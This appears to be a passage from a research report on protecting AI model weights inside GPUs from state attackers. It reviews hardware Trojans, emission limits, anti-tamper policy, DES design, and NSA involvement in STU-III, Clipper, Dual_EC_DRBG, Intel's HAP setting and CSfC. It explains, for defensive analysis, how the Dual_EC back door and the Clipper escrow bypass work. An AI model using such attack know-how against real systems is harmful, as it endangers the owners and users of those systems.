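Thiergart and colleagues require acceptance tests on a sample of accelerators, but these tests check only that the security features work. A separate rule requires physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. These inspections could reveal a counterfeit or an extra piece of silicon in the package.

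Even the functional tests can be hard to interpret. Gu and colleagues, for instance, had to ask Nvidia to explain values that the host could read on an H100. A laboratory would need the vendor to explain such values before it could honestly record a pass.

Every sampled chip would almost certainly pass the tests even if it contained a Trojan that activates only on a secret 64-bit number. A tester who tried a billion random numbers a second for a year would have about a 0.2% chance of triggering it.

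The US government's general description of this control includes penetration testing and tests with deliberately malformed inputs, but the draft's instructions for accelerators include neither. Adding fault injection and leakage tests on the key-handling circuits would be a fairly cheap improvement, since testing a few chips of each model would be enough to look for design weaknesses. A laboratory could also ask the vendor for machine-checked proofs of the root of trust and memory firewall, and for an independent comparison of a few chips with the layout.

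The protections around the accelerator are easier to check. An engineer can put a transmitter inside a shielded rack and measure how much of the signal gets out. The device that caps outgoing data can be simple enough to verify formally, and a laboratory can put two of these devices from different suppliers in series.

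## What do governments know about chip security that is not public?

An engineer can measure how much signal escapes from a shielded rack, but needs a limit to judge whether that is too much. The US government has set such limits for its own equipment and keeps most of them secret. Its glossaries, directives and audits give a rough idea of what else it keeps secret about hardware security, and declassified papers show how far ahead of the public it used to be.

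### Limits on emissions

The US government has released only part of its main document on emissions, a 1992 laboratory test standard called NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92. Cryptome (1999), a website that collects government documents, hosts a transcription whose headings mention the number of measurements, certification of test instruments and "correlated emanations", presumably emissions that vary with the data. NIST's glossary entry *TEMPEST certified equipment or system* lists three levels of equipment, from most to least containment of classified signals. According to the trade publication Test & Measurement Tips, the tests apply at distances of 1, 20 and 100 metres, but most specifics are classified.

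No test can show that a device leaks nothing, so the limits would help designers by showing how strong a leak can be before a skilled eavesdropper can use it. Without that figure, a company has to guess or pay for more shielding than it needs. The Foundation for American Innovation found that commercial standards rarely recommend sufficient emission controls outside classified sites. But tests that start a metre away mainly help people who design racks, boards and power supplies, and would not show whether a chip resists a probe on its surface.

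### Type 1 equipment

The NSA certifies equipment that encrypts classified information, traditionally called Type 1 and now officially called an "NSA-approved product". NIST's glossary entry *nsa approved product* requires approved algorithms and development under "established NSA business processes", but a designer can't tell from this what to build. Curtiss-Wright, which sells Type 1 storage, notes in *type1 media encryption* that much of the information about Type 1 encryption is classified.

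Some of the algorithms are also secret, but an accelerator would not need them. The US government has allowed AES for Top Secret information since 2003, provided the NSA approves the product that uses it. The more useful secrets are probably about implementation, such as how a circuit should behave when a part fails, or how to keep unencrypted data from reaching an output meant for encrypted data. A chip designer could apply these rules directly to an encryption engine or a root of trust.

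The equipment is often less secret than the requirements it must meet. The US Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which manages arms sales to allies, says that some NSA-approved devices, such as a radio containing a small Type 1 module, are unclassified until someone loads a key. A similar module in an accelerator could hold the keys and encrypt the links, but the weights would still be unencrypted in the arithmetic units outside the module.

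### Anti-tamper work

The US Department of Defense adopted an anti-tamper policy in 1999 to protect weapons that might be exported, stolen or lost in combat, according to *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a report by GAO, the auditor of the US Congress. An enemy who captures a missile has time to take it apart, as does a thief who steals an accelerator. The Air Force leads the programme under the department's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) directive. Outsiders can learn little about its methods. Even the template for an anti-tamper plan comes from a website that requires a government identity card, according to *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's training university.

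The programme could offer chip designers intrusion sensors, protective coatings and ways to erase keys. A record of which designs government laboratories had defeated might be even more useful, since nobody has published an independent attack on an accelerator enclosure.

But the military itself has had trouble using this knowledge. In 2004 GAO reported that programme managers found the policy difficult to apply, partly because deciding which technologies were critical was subjective. In 2008 it warned that managers might choose a poor solution or leave some technologies unprotected. The department has issued new directives since, but the audits show that a government can have good techniques and still build weapons without them.

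### How other states attack

Governments also learn from attacks on their own equipment. *TEMPEST*, an article from the NSA's internal journal, describes how an officer in Japan in 1962 found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital across the street from a US cipher centre. It was gone by the next day. In 1964 Americans found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy, and a metal grid buried in the ceiling above the communications area. The microphones worried the NSA because it had discovered that an ordinary microphone in the same room could record a cipher machine's sound clearly enough for an eavesdropper to extract information.

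Intelligence about an enemy's methods would help a designer choose which attacks to defend against first, because a company can imagine hundreds of attacks on an accelerator and can't stop them all. But an agency is probably least willing to share this intelligence, because a list of an enemy's methods can reveal how the agency learned of them. The article dates from 1972, according to a press report reposted by Information Security News, and much of the text under the headings "Seismics", "Flooding" and "Anomalies" is still hidden in the released copy.

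### Forty-two years ahead

The US discovered the emissions problem by accident in 1943. An engineer at Bell Labs was testing a military encryption device when he noticed a spike on an instrument across the room each time the device advanced a step. He could read the message from the spikes. The Army doubted that this would work outside a laboratory, so the engineers set up in a New York building about 80 feet from an Army cipher centre. They recorded signals for an hour and recovered about 75% of the messages within three or four hours. The Dutch engineer Wim van Eck published the first unclassified paper on the problem 42 years later.

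By 1955 the NSA also knew that the voltage on a rotor cipher machine's power line varied with the number of rotors moving. A chip's power use can similarly depend on how many bits change. Paul Kocher and his colleagues made power analysis of chips public in 1998. The NSA article does not show whether the agency had also developed the statistical methods that Kocher's group used.

### The cipher that resisted an unpublished attack

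The Data Encryption Standard (DES) shows how secret knowledge can strengthen a commercial design. IBM developed the cipher around 1974 after a bank asked for a way to protect messages from cash machines, and the US adopted it as a national standard in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons behind its design. Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, explained them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

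DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round combines half of the message with part of the key, flipping a message bit wherever the key has a 1. It then uses eight fixed tables, called S-boxes, to replace each group of six bits with four bits. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker has the cipher encrypt two messages, a and b, that differ in a known way. If ⊕ stands for the flipping operation and k for the key, then

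(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to an S-box without knowing the key. If that difference often produces a particular output difference, the attacker can predict how the difference will pass through many rounds and use pairs that match the prediction to work out the key.

The IBM team chose tables, called S-boxes, in which any input difference leads to the same output difference at most a quarter of the time. It also arranged the wiring between rounds so that the attacker's prediction passes through at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. Over the 12 rounds that matter in the best version of the attack, the prediction passes through at least about 19 S-boxes, so the chance that all of it holds is at most about (1/4)¹⁹, or one in 275 billion.

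Outside researchers published differential cryptanalysis only around 1990. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, used it to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their later attack on all 16 rounds needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, each encrypted by a machine holding the secret key. That is more than a million gigabytes of data, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

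IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret after discussions with the NSA because it could break many other ciphers, according to Don Coppersmith, who helped design the Data Encryption Standard (DES) at IBM. Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own design, but anyone can check the cipher's published tables. *Data Encryption Standard*, an encyclopaedia article, reports that they resist the attack much better than random tables would. It also cites the journalist Steven Levy's account that IBM's own researchers discovered the method and the NSA asked them to keep it secret.

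DES also had weaknesses. The NSA wanted a 48-bit key instead of IBM's 64 bits, and they compromised on 56. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days by trying keys one after another. The designers seem to have missed linear cryptanalysis, an attack that Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. It required about 9 trillion known messages, far fewer than Biham and Shamir's attack.

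### Is the lead shrinking?

Two more cases help show how long such leads last. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, at the British agency GCHQ, invented a form of public-key encryption, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented it independently in 1977. In 1993 the US government published SHA, an NSA algorithm that computes short fingerprints of files. In 1995 the NSA had SHA changed to correct a flaw that the agency did not describe. Two French researchers published an attack on the original version in 1998.

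| Discovery | Known in secret | Made public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions can reveal messages | 1943 | 1985 | 42 years |
| Power use can reveal a cipher machine's workings | By 1955 | 1998 | At least 43 years |
| Public-key encryption | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |
| The flaw in SHA | 1995 | 1998 | 3 years |

The leads seem to get shorter, but the table can include only secrets that have come out. If an agency discovered a new way to read a chip in 2005 and has kept it secret since, it would be missing from the table.

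There are better reasons to think the lead has shrunk. Since the 1990s, bank cards and pay-television cards have given criminals a reason to attack chips and companies a reason to pay for defences. Universities have published many attacks and countermeasures, including the masking schemes that a designer would use today. Outsiders have also found mistakes in the NSA's own work. In 1994, for example, Matt Blaze reported a flaw in the Clipper chip, which was designed for encrypted telephones.

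Agencies can also lose what they know. After the Second World War, most of the people who had worked on the Bell Labs discovery went back to civilian life, and the military dispersed or destroyed the files. The CIA rediscovered the problem in 1951, in the same model of device.

Government experience may also transfer poorly to GPUs. Military cipher equipment is made in small numbers and uses far less power than a large accelerator. Even so, when Bell Labs enclosed its encryption device to contain its emissions, the device became hard to cool and maintain. The Army rejected the enclosed device and told commanders to control an area about 100 feet across instead. Enclosing an accelerator creates the same two problems with much more heat, and there is no public sign that any government has solved them.

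Governments therefore probably have their largest advantage in attacking chips and detecting faint signals, and their smallest in designing a fast chip that gives off a kilowatt of heat. Nvidia might learn more from an agency that reviewed its design and attacked samples than from one that gave it a design of its own.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment, as long as the key remains secret. A user can change a stolen key in minutes, but replacing every machine takes years. On this view, a good chip should not need a secret design, and anyone can buy a commercial chip and study it anyway. The DES cipher mostly met this standard, since publishing its design criteria in 1994 did not make it easier to break.

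The principle works because a key can have so many possible values that knowing the rest of the system barely helps. A tamper sensor has no such key. Suppose sensors cover 20 of 100 places on a chip's surface and an attacker has to drill at any ten of those places. An attacker who doesn't know the layout has about a 10% chance of avoiding every sensor, but one who knows the layout can avoid them all.

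Secrecy therefore adds some protection. The US government catalogue on which the draft SL5 standard builds recommends obfuscation to make reverse engineering slower and more expensive. How much secrecy helps depends on how easily an attacker can get chips to practice on. An enemy may capture only one or two examples of a missile, but a state could buy 20 accelerators at $30,000 each and ruin them all for $600,000, less than a thousandth of an SL5 attacker's budget.

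A manufacturer could use a different layout for each unit, so that attackers who practiced on one would not learn where the sensors were on the next. The layout would then work somewhat like a very weak key. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, a thief who stole ten accelerators would probably get into at least one of them, whereas ten guesses at a 256-bit key would have almost no chance of succeeding.

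Agencies also keep secrets to protect their own attacks, a reason that Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't address. IBM and the NSA hid the design criteria of the DES cipher to stop other countries from learning differential cryptanalysis, not to keep DES secure. Outsiders still worked out several of the criteria by studying the published tables. An agency that helps to harden a commercial GPU takes the same risk, since a foreign laboratory may infer the attack from the defence.

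### What private companies can't get

The draft SL5 standard tries to reach government-level security with resources that a private company can obtain, so it has to find substitutes for several resources that are unavailable to companies.

| Government resource | Who can normally use it | Private substitute in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 network encryptors | Government and its contractors | Two FIPS 140-3 Level 3 encryptors from different suppliers |
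| Trusted Foundry | Government and companies working on its contracts | Lists of approved manufacturers, plus inspection |
| Official accreditation of secure rooms | Government and its contractors | Approval by the company's own security chief or site security manager |
| Security clearances | Government and its contractors | Private vetting |

Thiergart and colleagues call Type 1 a higher standard than FIPS 140-3 Level 3 and suggest that laboratories may prefer it if the government cooperates. They leave open whether Level 3 is enough for this adversary. An outsider can't settle the question by comparing the two standards, because the Type 1 requirements are secret. The choice also affects only the links between sites, so a better network encryptor would not protect weights inside an accelerator.

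They describe the Trusted Foundry as potentially useful for "some components". Those could include network encryptors or a separate security chip, which don't need the newest manufacturing process, but not a competitive accelerator, which does.

Self-accreditation may be the weakest substitute. Government rules require an official to approve a secure room before anyone uses it for sensitive intelligence. Under the draft, an employee of the company decides whether a data centre is ready, after the company has spent billions of dollars on it and wants to start using it. A government inspector would be more independent and might know how other states have broken into similar rooms. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A company could reduce the conflict of interest by hiring an outside inspector, but that inspector might still lack access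 to the classified knowledge.

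## Has classified assurance been built into commercial products before?

The NSA has shared classified knowledge with private companies before, and has also shaped commercial products less openly. The results range from a secure telephone that the US government used for about two decades to a random-number generator that cryptographers now advise against using.

### Secret ciphers in sealed modules

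For most of the Cold War, the NSA designed its own cipher equipment and paid contractors to build it. In the 1980s it offered companies a different arrangement, the Commercial COMSEC (communications security) Endorsement Program. According to NIST's glossary entry *commercial COMSEC evaluation program (CCEP)*, which uses the programme's later name, industry designs and makes the product, while the NSA supplies standards, algorithms, evaluations and guidance.

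The vendor put the NSA's classified algorithm into a sealed module and built the module into its own equipment. Type 1 modules protected classified information, and Type 2 modules protected sensitive but unclassified information. According to a later NSA description of the scheme, *Commercial COMSEC Evaluation Program*, the agency evaluated only products of "direct and obvious benefit" to military customers because its resources were limited.

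The best-known product of this approach is the STU-III, a secure telephone. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA developed the standard with Motorola in 1985 and 1986. By 1987 Motorola, AT&T and General Electric were making STU-IIIs about the size of a normal desk phone, with a target price of $2,000. When two users switched to secure mode, their phones set up a new key for that call. Each phone also needed a small removable device that held part of its secret information. Without the device, the phone was unclassified and could stay on an ordinary desk.

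The US government made sure the vendors had customers. An instruction called NACSI 6002 required defence contractors to send classified and sensitive information only through NSA-approved equipment. One issue of the declassified *Telecommunications Protection Bulletin* covered the endorsement programme and the new telephone, and included the instruction and a list of vendors to contact.

Vendors sold hundreds of thousands of STU-IIIs, and the NSA supported them until the end of 2009. The agency still has not published several of the ciphers that Crypto Museum lists for Type 1 equipment, such as BATON and SAVILLE. The STU-III therefore succeeded in getting classified security into equipment from commercial vendors, but outsiders could not check how strong that security was.

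The NSA had less success with banks. In 1986 it announced that it would stop endorsing new products based on the public DES cipher and would steer users towards the secret algorithms in its modules. Banks objected, having already built DES into their systems and their international standards. The government renewed DES as a national standard in 1988.

### A telephone with a spare key for the government

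In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600D, a box that encrypted ordinary telephone calls with DES. The US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories during these events, describes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) how the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it.

The alternative was the Clipper chip, announced in April 1993. It contained Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, in a package designed to resist reverse engineering. It also included key escrow, a way for the government to recover the key to any call. The manufacturer, Mykotronx, gave each chip its own unit key, and two government agencies each held half of the information needed to reconstruct it. Two chips had to exchange a 128-bit message called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF)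 before they could communicate.

| Part of the LEAF | Length |
|---|---|
| Serial number of the chip | 32 bits |
| Key for this call, encrypted with the chip's unit key | 80 bits |
| Checksum | 16 bits |

Each chip encrypted the whole LEAF with a second secret key, which was the same in every chip. Police with a wiretap could decrypt the LEAF, read the serial number, request the two halves of the unit key and then recover the key for the call. The receiving chip did not decrypt anything until it received a valid LEAF, so that users couldn't leave it out.

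Many people asked why they should trust a cipher they couldn't see. The government gave five outside cryptographers access to Skipjack. They reviewed only the cipher, not the rest of the system, and reported in 1993 that they had found no significant risk of anyone breaking the cipher by a shortcut.

Blaze examined the rest using sample cards from the NSA, which contained a closely related chip. The NSA agreed that he could publish what he found. He sent the chip many slightly different inputs and watched which ones it accepted, without opening it or learning its secrets. The chip rejected a valid LEAF if any single bit was changed, and it also rejected a LEAF reused from an earlier key. But the receiving chip couldn't check the sender's serial number or unit key, so it had to rely on the checksum.

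A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could feed random 128-bit numbers to their own chip until it accepted one. This would take about 65,536 attempts on average, or about 22 minutes at 50 attempts a second. A 32-bit checksum would have raised that to nearly three years, but the other two parts of the LEAF left no room for one. The other party's chip would accept the same number, but a wiretapper who decrypted it would get nonsense. The two users would then have the full strength of Skipjack without giving the government a way to recover their key.

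Blaze circulated his findings in spring 1994 and published them as *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994). An article in the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) archive quotes an AT&T spokesman, who objected that the test card gave users access to the LEAF and Clipper did not. This made the attack harder on a telephone, but Blaze could have removed the chip from the phone and wired it to a computer. The long search would also be more of a nuisance before a call than before an email. NIST (1994) replied that the technology had met its basic design objective and was still the only one of its kind.

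AT&T was the only company that made a full Clipper product, a phone that cost more than $1,000. The government agreed to buy a significant quantity in return for AT&T's cooperation, but few other customers wanted it. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw he found, because a database of everyone's keys would have attracted spies and Clipper needed special hardware at a time when software could encrypt data almost for free.

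In 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper, the NSA declassified Skipjack. Within months, outside cryptographers found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, but they did not break the full cipher. The outside panel's assessment of the cipher seems to have been right, but it didn't persuade people to buy telephones that the government could tap.

### A random-number generator with a possible master key

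Clipper's designers announced its back door, but the NSA probably hid the next one in a 2006 NIST standard for generating random numbers. The standard approved four methods. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was far slower than the others. It depended on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and the standard did not explain how the NSA had chosen Q.

Points on such a curve can be added together. Adding P to itself s times gives a point written sP, which is quick to calculate, but working backwards from sP to s is infeasible. If x(…) stands for the first coordinate of a point and s for the generator's secret state, each step works like this:

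r = x(sP)

output = x(rQ), without its first 16 bits

next s = x(rP)

Suppose someone chose the two points so that P = dQ and kept the number d. From one output, that person can reconstruct rQ by trying all 65,536 values of the missing 16 bits. Multiplying by d then gives

d × rQ = r × dQ = rP

which reveals the next secret state and every later output. To anyone who doesn't know d, the output looks almost perfectly random. If a device uses such a generator to create encryption keys, the holder of d may be able to read its traffic.

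Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a cryptography conference in 2007. They did not claim that the NSA had kept d, and nobody could prove it from the standard. NIST left the generator in place. Vendors could generate their own points, but a product had to use the published ones to get FIPS 140 certification, which pushed vendors towards the suspect points.

The security company RSA made the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its programming toolkits in 2004. In September 2013, press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents indicated that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and NIST told people to stop using the generator. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a contract that made the generator the default. RSA denied ever knowingly putting a back door in its products. NIST later removed the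 generator from the standard.

The NSA has never publicly confirmed that it held d, but the case against the generator is strong. In 2015 it also became clear that someone else could exploit the same design. The network company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Outside researchers showed that the firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own Q, and that an intruder had replaced that Q in 2012. With only that number changed, whoever chose the new one could have read customers' encrypted traffic.

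DES users also had to accept unexplained numbers that the NSA had influenced, and those numbers turned out to protect them. A buyer in 1977 or 2006 had little way of knowing whether such numbers made a product more or less secure.

### The switch in Intel's chips

Most modern computers with Intel processors contain a second, much smaller computer called the Management Engine. It sits in a chip that carries nearly all the traffic between the main processor and other devices, so it can reach almost any data on the machine. Its firmware is proprietary. In 2017 researchers found a critical flaw in a remote-management feature that depends on the engine, but owners could not simply remove the engine because it starts the main processor.

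*Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, a report from the security company Positive Technologies, describes a way to shut down most of Intel's Management Engine (ME). Mark Ermolov, Maxim Goryachy and a colleague extracted configuration files from software that Intel gives to motherboard makers. One setting in the files had the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable". The High Assurance Platform was an NSA programme for building trustworthy computers from commercial parts. The NSA publicly acknowledged the programme, listing it in the menu of its web page *Commercial Solutions for Classified Program*, archived in 2013, along with a scheme for industry partners.

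When the researchers changed the setting from 0 to 1, the engine still started the computer's hardware but stopped before launching its main programs and no longer responded to commands. Intel confirmed that it had added the option at the request of equipment manufacturers whose customer was evaluating the NSA's programme. The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) observed that the NSA might well want to turn off a feature that presents a security risk.

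The chip does not seem to have contained anything classified. The government contributed a requirement, which Intel met with a setting that other customers didn't know about. Once the researchers had published the setting, anyone with the right equipment could use it. Two small computer makers announced later that year that they would disable the engine in their laptops.

The switch protects against flaws in the programs it disables, but not in those that still run to start the computer. In *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, a message to a firmware developers' mailing list, Pearson (2017) objects that the engine is limited rather than disabled and that attackers can still exploit what remains. Intel also told the researchers that the option had received only limited validation and was not officially supported. Government customers may have done their own tests, but other users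 had almost no evidence that the feature worked.

### Two ordinary locks

Under Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), US government customers protect classified data with two layers of commercial encryption, one inside the other. The encryption uses public algorithms, and CSfC puts no secret into the product. NSA policy makes CSfC the first option to consider, although the agency still supports specially built government equipment for needs that commercial products can't meet.

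The second layer is there in case the first one fails. Curtiss-Wright's *What is Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC)?* explains that a single layer would be enough if everyone implemented it properly, but someone may configure it badly or an attacker may find a flaw. Sigma Defense, which installs these systems, calls this the Rule of Two and describes it as two completely independent layers from different vendors. *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion* (Southworth, 2020) reports that the NSA had relaxed the rule to allow two products from one manufacturer if their code is independent.

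The benefit depends heavily on that independence. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating each layer. If the layers fail independently, the attacker defeats both 1% of the time. But if there is a 2% chance that both layers share a flaw, perhaps in borrowed software, the chance of defeating both rises to about 2.7%, even though the chance of defeating each one is still 10%.

The NSA publishes documents called capability packages, which set the requirements for each type of system, such as a link between two sites or an encrypted laptop. Independent laboratories test the components, and customers register the finished system with the agency. According to NSA's *Capability Packages*, each package has a classified risk assessment, which government customers can obtain over classified networks. An equipment vendor can therefore build a suitable product without seeing classified information,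 while the NSA uses what it knows about attacks to decide which combinations of components are secure enough.

The programme is still active, and the NSA updated its main packages in March 2026. However, its two layers cost more to run and add delay. General Dynamics Mission Systems, which sells Type 1 equipment and so has an interest in the comparison, describes CSfC as suitable for information up to Secret and Type 1 for Top Secret. It also points out that CSfC customers share the risk, and they do take on more of the work of configuring and maintaining the system.

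The package for stored data protects the data on a lost device while the device is switched off, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody has tampered with the device before its owner gets it back. This limit matters for accelerators too.

### Which lessons apply to a GPU?

| Case | Buyers | What happened to the secret | Did the agency want access? | Could outsiders test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STU-III | Government and its contractors | Ciphers still unpublished | No sign of it | Hardly at all |
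| Clipper | Mostly government | NSA published the cipher in 1998 | Yes, openly | Yes, through the chip's interface |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Companies and their customers | Nobody has revealed d, if it exists | Probably | Yes, the algorithm was public |
| Intel's HAP setting | Anyone who bought the chip | Researchers found it in 2017 | No sign of it | Partly, by reverse engineering |
| CSfC | Government | Risk assessments are still classified, but government customers can get them | No sign of it | Yes, the products are on open sale |

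The STU-III and CSfC both had customers who needed the NSA's approval. Clipper was voluntary for everyone outside the government, and a private buyer could choose cheaper encryption with no spare key. The government buys few GPUs compared with the rest of the market, so its orders alone can't create the same demand. It could create that demand by requiring AI laboratories to protect certain models with approved hardware, much as it told defence contractors which telephones to use.

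Such a market might be large enough to interest a vendor. If the three STU-III manufacturers sold 300,000 phones at $2,000 each, they shared $600 million in revenue, or somewhat under $2 billion in today's money. One laboratory's order for 100,000 accelerators would be worth about $3 billion. But a secure telephone only had to carry a conversation, so buyers had little reason to want a faster one. A hardened accelerator would have to compete with the ordinary version on speed, and Nvidia can probably sell all the ordinary ones it makes.

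The STU-III is weaker evidence that a classified design could survive inside a GPU. The government controlled who could have a Type 1 phone, while almost anyone can buy a GPU or rent time on one. Skipjack was more widely available, and no public account describes anyone extracting it from a chip. But Clipper sold poorly, so few people had a reason to try, and the NSA published the cipher after five years. An accelerator holding a government secret would be in data centres around the world, and foreign laboratories would have a strong reason to open it.

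Two other ways of handling secrets would transfer better. The STU-III phone became unclassified when its user removed the key device. An accelerator could similarly leave the factory with no valuable secrets and receive its keys only after installation in a guarded building. CSfC goes further by keeping the classified analysis out of the product. An agency could tell Nvidia which of several enclosure designs to use without explaining how it had defeated the others, although a foreign laboratory might guess some of the reasons from the choice.

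Clipper and probably Dual_EC_DRBG failed their users because the NSA wanted to read some of the traffic it was helping to protect. The NSA had little reason to want a weakness in the STU-III, because American secrets depended on the phone. GPUs fall between these cases. The US government wants to keep American model weights away from other states, but the same GPUs also run in foreign data centres whose data its intelligence agencies may want to read. A version sold only to American laboratories would reduce this conflict but would also shrink the market.

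Combining security with enforcement would repeat Clipper's problem more directly. Petrie's licensing blocks and the flexHEG design would both let someone other than the owner limit what an accelerator does. There may be good reasons to want that. But if the only hardened accelerator on sale included such a control, some laboratories would refuse it for the same reason private customers refused the Clipper phone. Those laboratories would then go without the protection.

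Letting an outsider experiment with Clipper worked well, and Blaze needed only a few sample cards, an ordinary computer and permission to publish. Nvidia or an agency could do the same with a new security block by giving researchers early samples and access to its full interface, even if the circuit inside stayed secret. This would be a good way to find mistakes in the rules the block enforces, like the one Blaze found. It would be much less likely to find a Trojan that waits for a secret trigger or a leak that only expensive equipment can detect.

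Publishing a design protects users only if someone acts on the flaws outsiders find. Shumow and Ferguson described the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG about six years before NIST told people to stop using it. For a GPU, a sensible rule would be to refuse any constant or circuit from an agency unless the agency can explain how it was chosen. A requirement to encrypt HBM or turn off the debugging port is much safer to accept, because Nvidia can implement it independently and a customer can see why it helps.

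Intel's setting suggests that the government doesn't always need a special chip. Nvidia could put a high-security mode in every GPU, with a fixed clock speed and fewer active control processors, and only the customers who used it would lose performance. The mode would add little to manufacturing costs because the silicon would be the same. But a mode meant to resist state attackers would need far more testing than Intel gave its setting, and somebody would have to pay for tests that most of Nvidia's customers don't need.

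The Rule of Two works for storage and for the links between accelerators, where the draft SL5 standard already uses a similar arrangement. It works less well for the accelerator itself, which needs the weights unencrypted. In principle, a laboratory could split each weight into two random shares, as in masking, and give one share to a chip from each of two vendors, so neither chip held the real weights. But the two chips would have to exchange data at every layer of the model, and floating-point numbers would be as awkward to split as they are inside a single chip. A more practical second layer of protection would be physical, such as an enclosure from a different company around an ordinary GPU. An attacker would then have to defeat the enclosure before reaching the chip, but a Trojan already in the chip would be inside both layers.

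## By what routes could classified assurance reach commercial GPUs now?

A government agency that knows how to attack chips could help to protect commercial GPUs in five ways:

- publish requirements based on what it knows, without explaining them
- give a secret design to engineers with security clearances at the chip company
- order a government version of the chip or its package
- put an ordinary GPU in an enclosure that the agency designed
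- test the chip by secret methods and report only whether it passed

These routes differ in how long a secret would last and in how well they would suit a company that designs a new accelerator every year and sells it worldwide.

### What a chip company can accommodate

Nvidia releases a new accelerator, or a major revision, about once a year, and engineers start on each one several years ahead. They can change its circuits fairly cheaply until tape-out, when the company sends the finished layout to the foundry. After that, changing the circuits requires new masks and months of waiting.

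Delay also hurts the customer. If accelerators double in speed every two years, a chip delayed 18 months by security work will be about 40% slower than the newest one on sale when it reaches the customer. That is a bigger loss of speed than the 10% to 20% that might come from encrypting and checking the memory.

The US government normally gives clearances only to American citizens, while Nvidia has large engineering teams in Israel and India. Under US export rules, letting a foreign citizen see controlled technology can count as exporting it, even inside the United States. Nvidia sends the finished layout to a foundry in Taiwan, so any secret built into the circuit would leave the United States before any chips were made.

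Government orders are also fairly small. In August 2026 Nvidia and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced that they would install 100,000 GPUs on secure infrastructure for US government work, some of it classified. According to ExecutiveBiz's *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*, this is part of a plan to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs to AWS in 2027 and 2028, so the government's share is about 5%. If a special version cost $500 million to develop, that would add $5,000 to the price of each chip when spread over 100,000 chips, but only $250 over 2 million.

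That share could grow. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Half of that would buy about 770,000 accelerators at $30,000 each. But the request is in a package that Republicans hoped to pass without Democratic votes, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the future of the Pentagon's budget as uncertain.

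### Requirements without reasons

If an agency found a way to read data travelling between a GPU and its HBM, it could require chips to encrypt that memory without revealing the attack. Only the agency's own staff would need clearances, though it might also clear one or two people at each vendor to check that the rule was practical. Nvidia's foreign engineers could design the feature, TSMC could manufacture the chips, and AMD and Google could follow the same rule.

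A state that bought the chip would learn how Nvidia met a public requirement, but it might learn more from the requirement itself. If the US demanded shielding at one unusual frequency, foreign laboratories would look for a signal there. The agency could hide its reason by covering a wide range of frequencies and requiring more shielding than its secret limit calls for. Each extra 10 decibels makes the public limit ten times stricter, which hides what the agency can detect but makes manufacturers pay for shielding they don't need.

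A rule that requires turning off a debugging port would add almost no overhead to the chip, while one that requires encrypting the memory would use chip area and power. A new rule could reach products when vendors next change their designs, in one to four years based on Petrie and Aarne's estimate for similar changes.

People are already adapting government rules for buildings in this way. Luis Cosio of the SL5 task force presented AI705 at a workshop in July 2026, according to an agenda from NIST (2026). AI705 adapts the US rules for secure intelligence rooms and covers emissions from AI data centres. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent for the inside of a GPU.

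It would be harder to write. An agency can safely tell designers to make the chip erase its keys when someone breaks in. But designers also need to know how small an intrusion the sensor must detect, and that figure may reveal how the agency itself breaks into chips. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a chip met a strict limit on leakage because, as IAPS points out, vendors keep their AI hardware designs private, and the hardware is difficult for independent researchers to study.

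### A secret circuit in a public chip

The agency could instead give the design of a tamper sensor or an encryption engine to a small group of cleared engineers at Nvidia. They would work in a secure room and tell their colleagues only the block's size, connections and timing, which is enough to fit it into the rest of the chip.

The block would need little space. An H100 has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, so a block of 100 million would take up about one of its 814 square millimetres. It would hardly affect performance if it stayed out of the path between the memory and the arithmetic units.

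But every chip sold would contain the secret, so a state with a good laboratory could buy some GPUs and photograph the block. If this took a year and customers kept the chip for five, the block would be no better than a public design for the last four. Secrets such as keys or the settings of a small configurable circuit could be left out of chips on open sale and loaded later, but a sensor's physical layout has to be built in.

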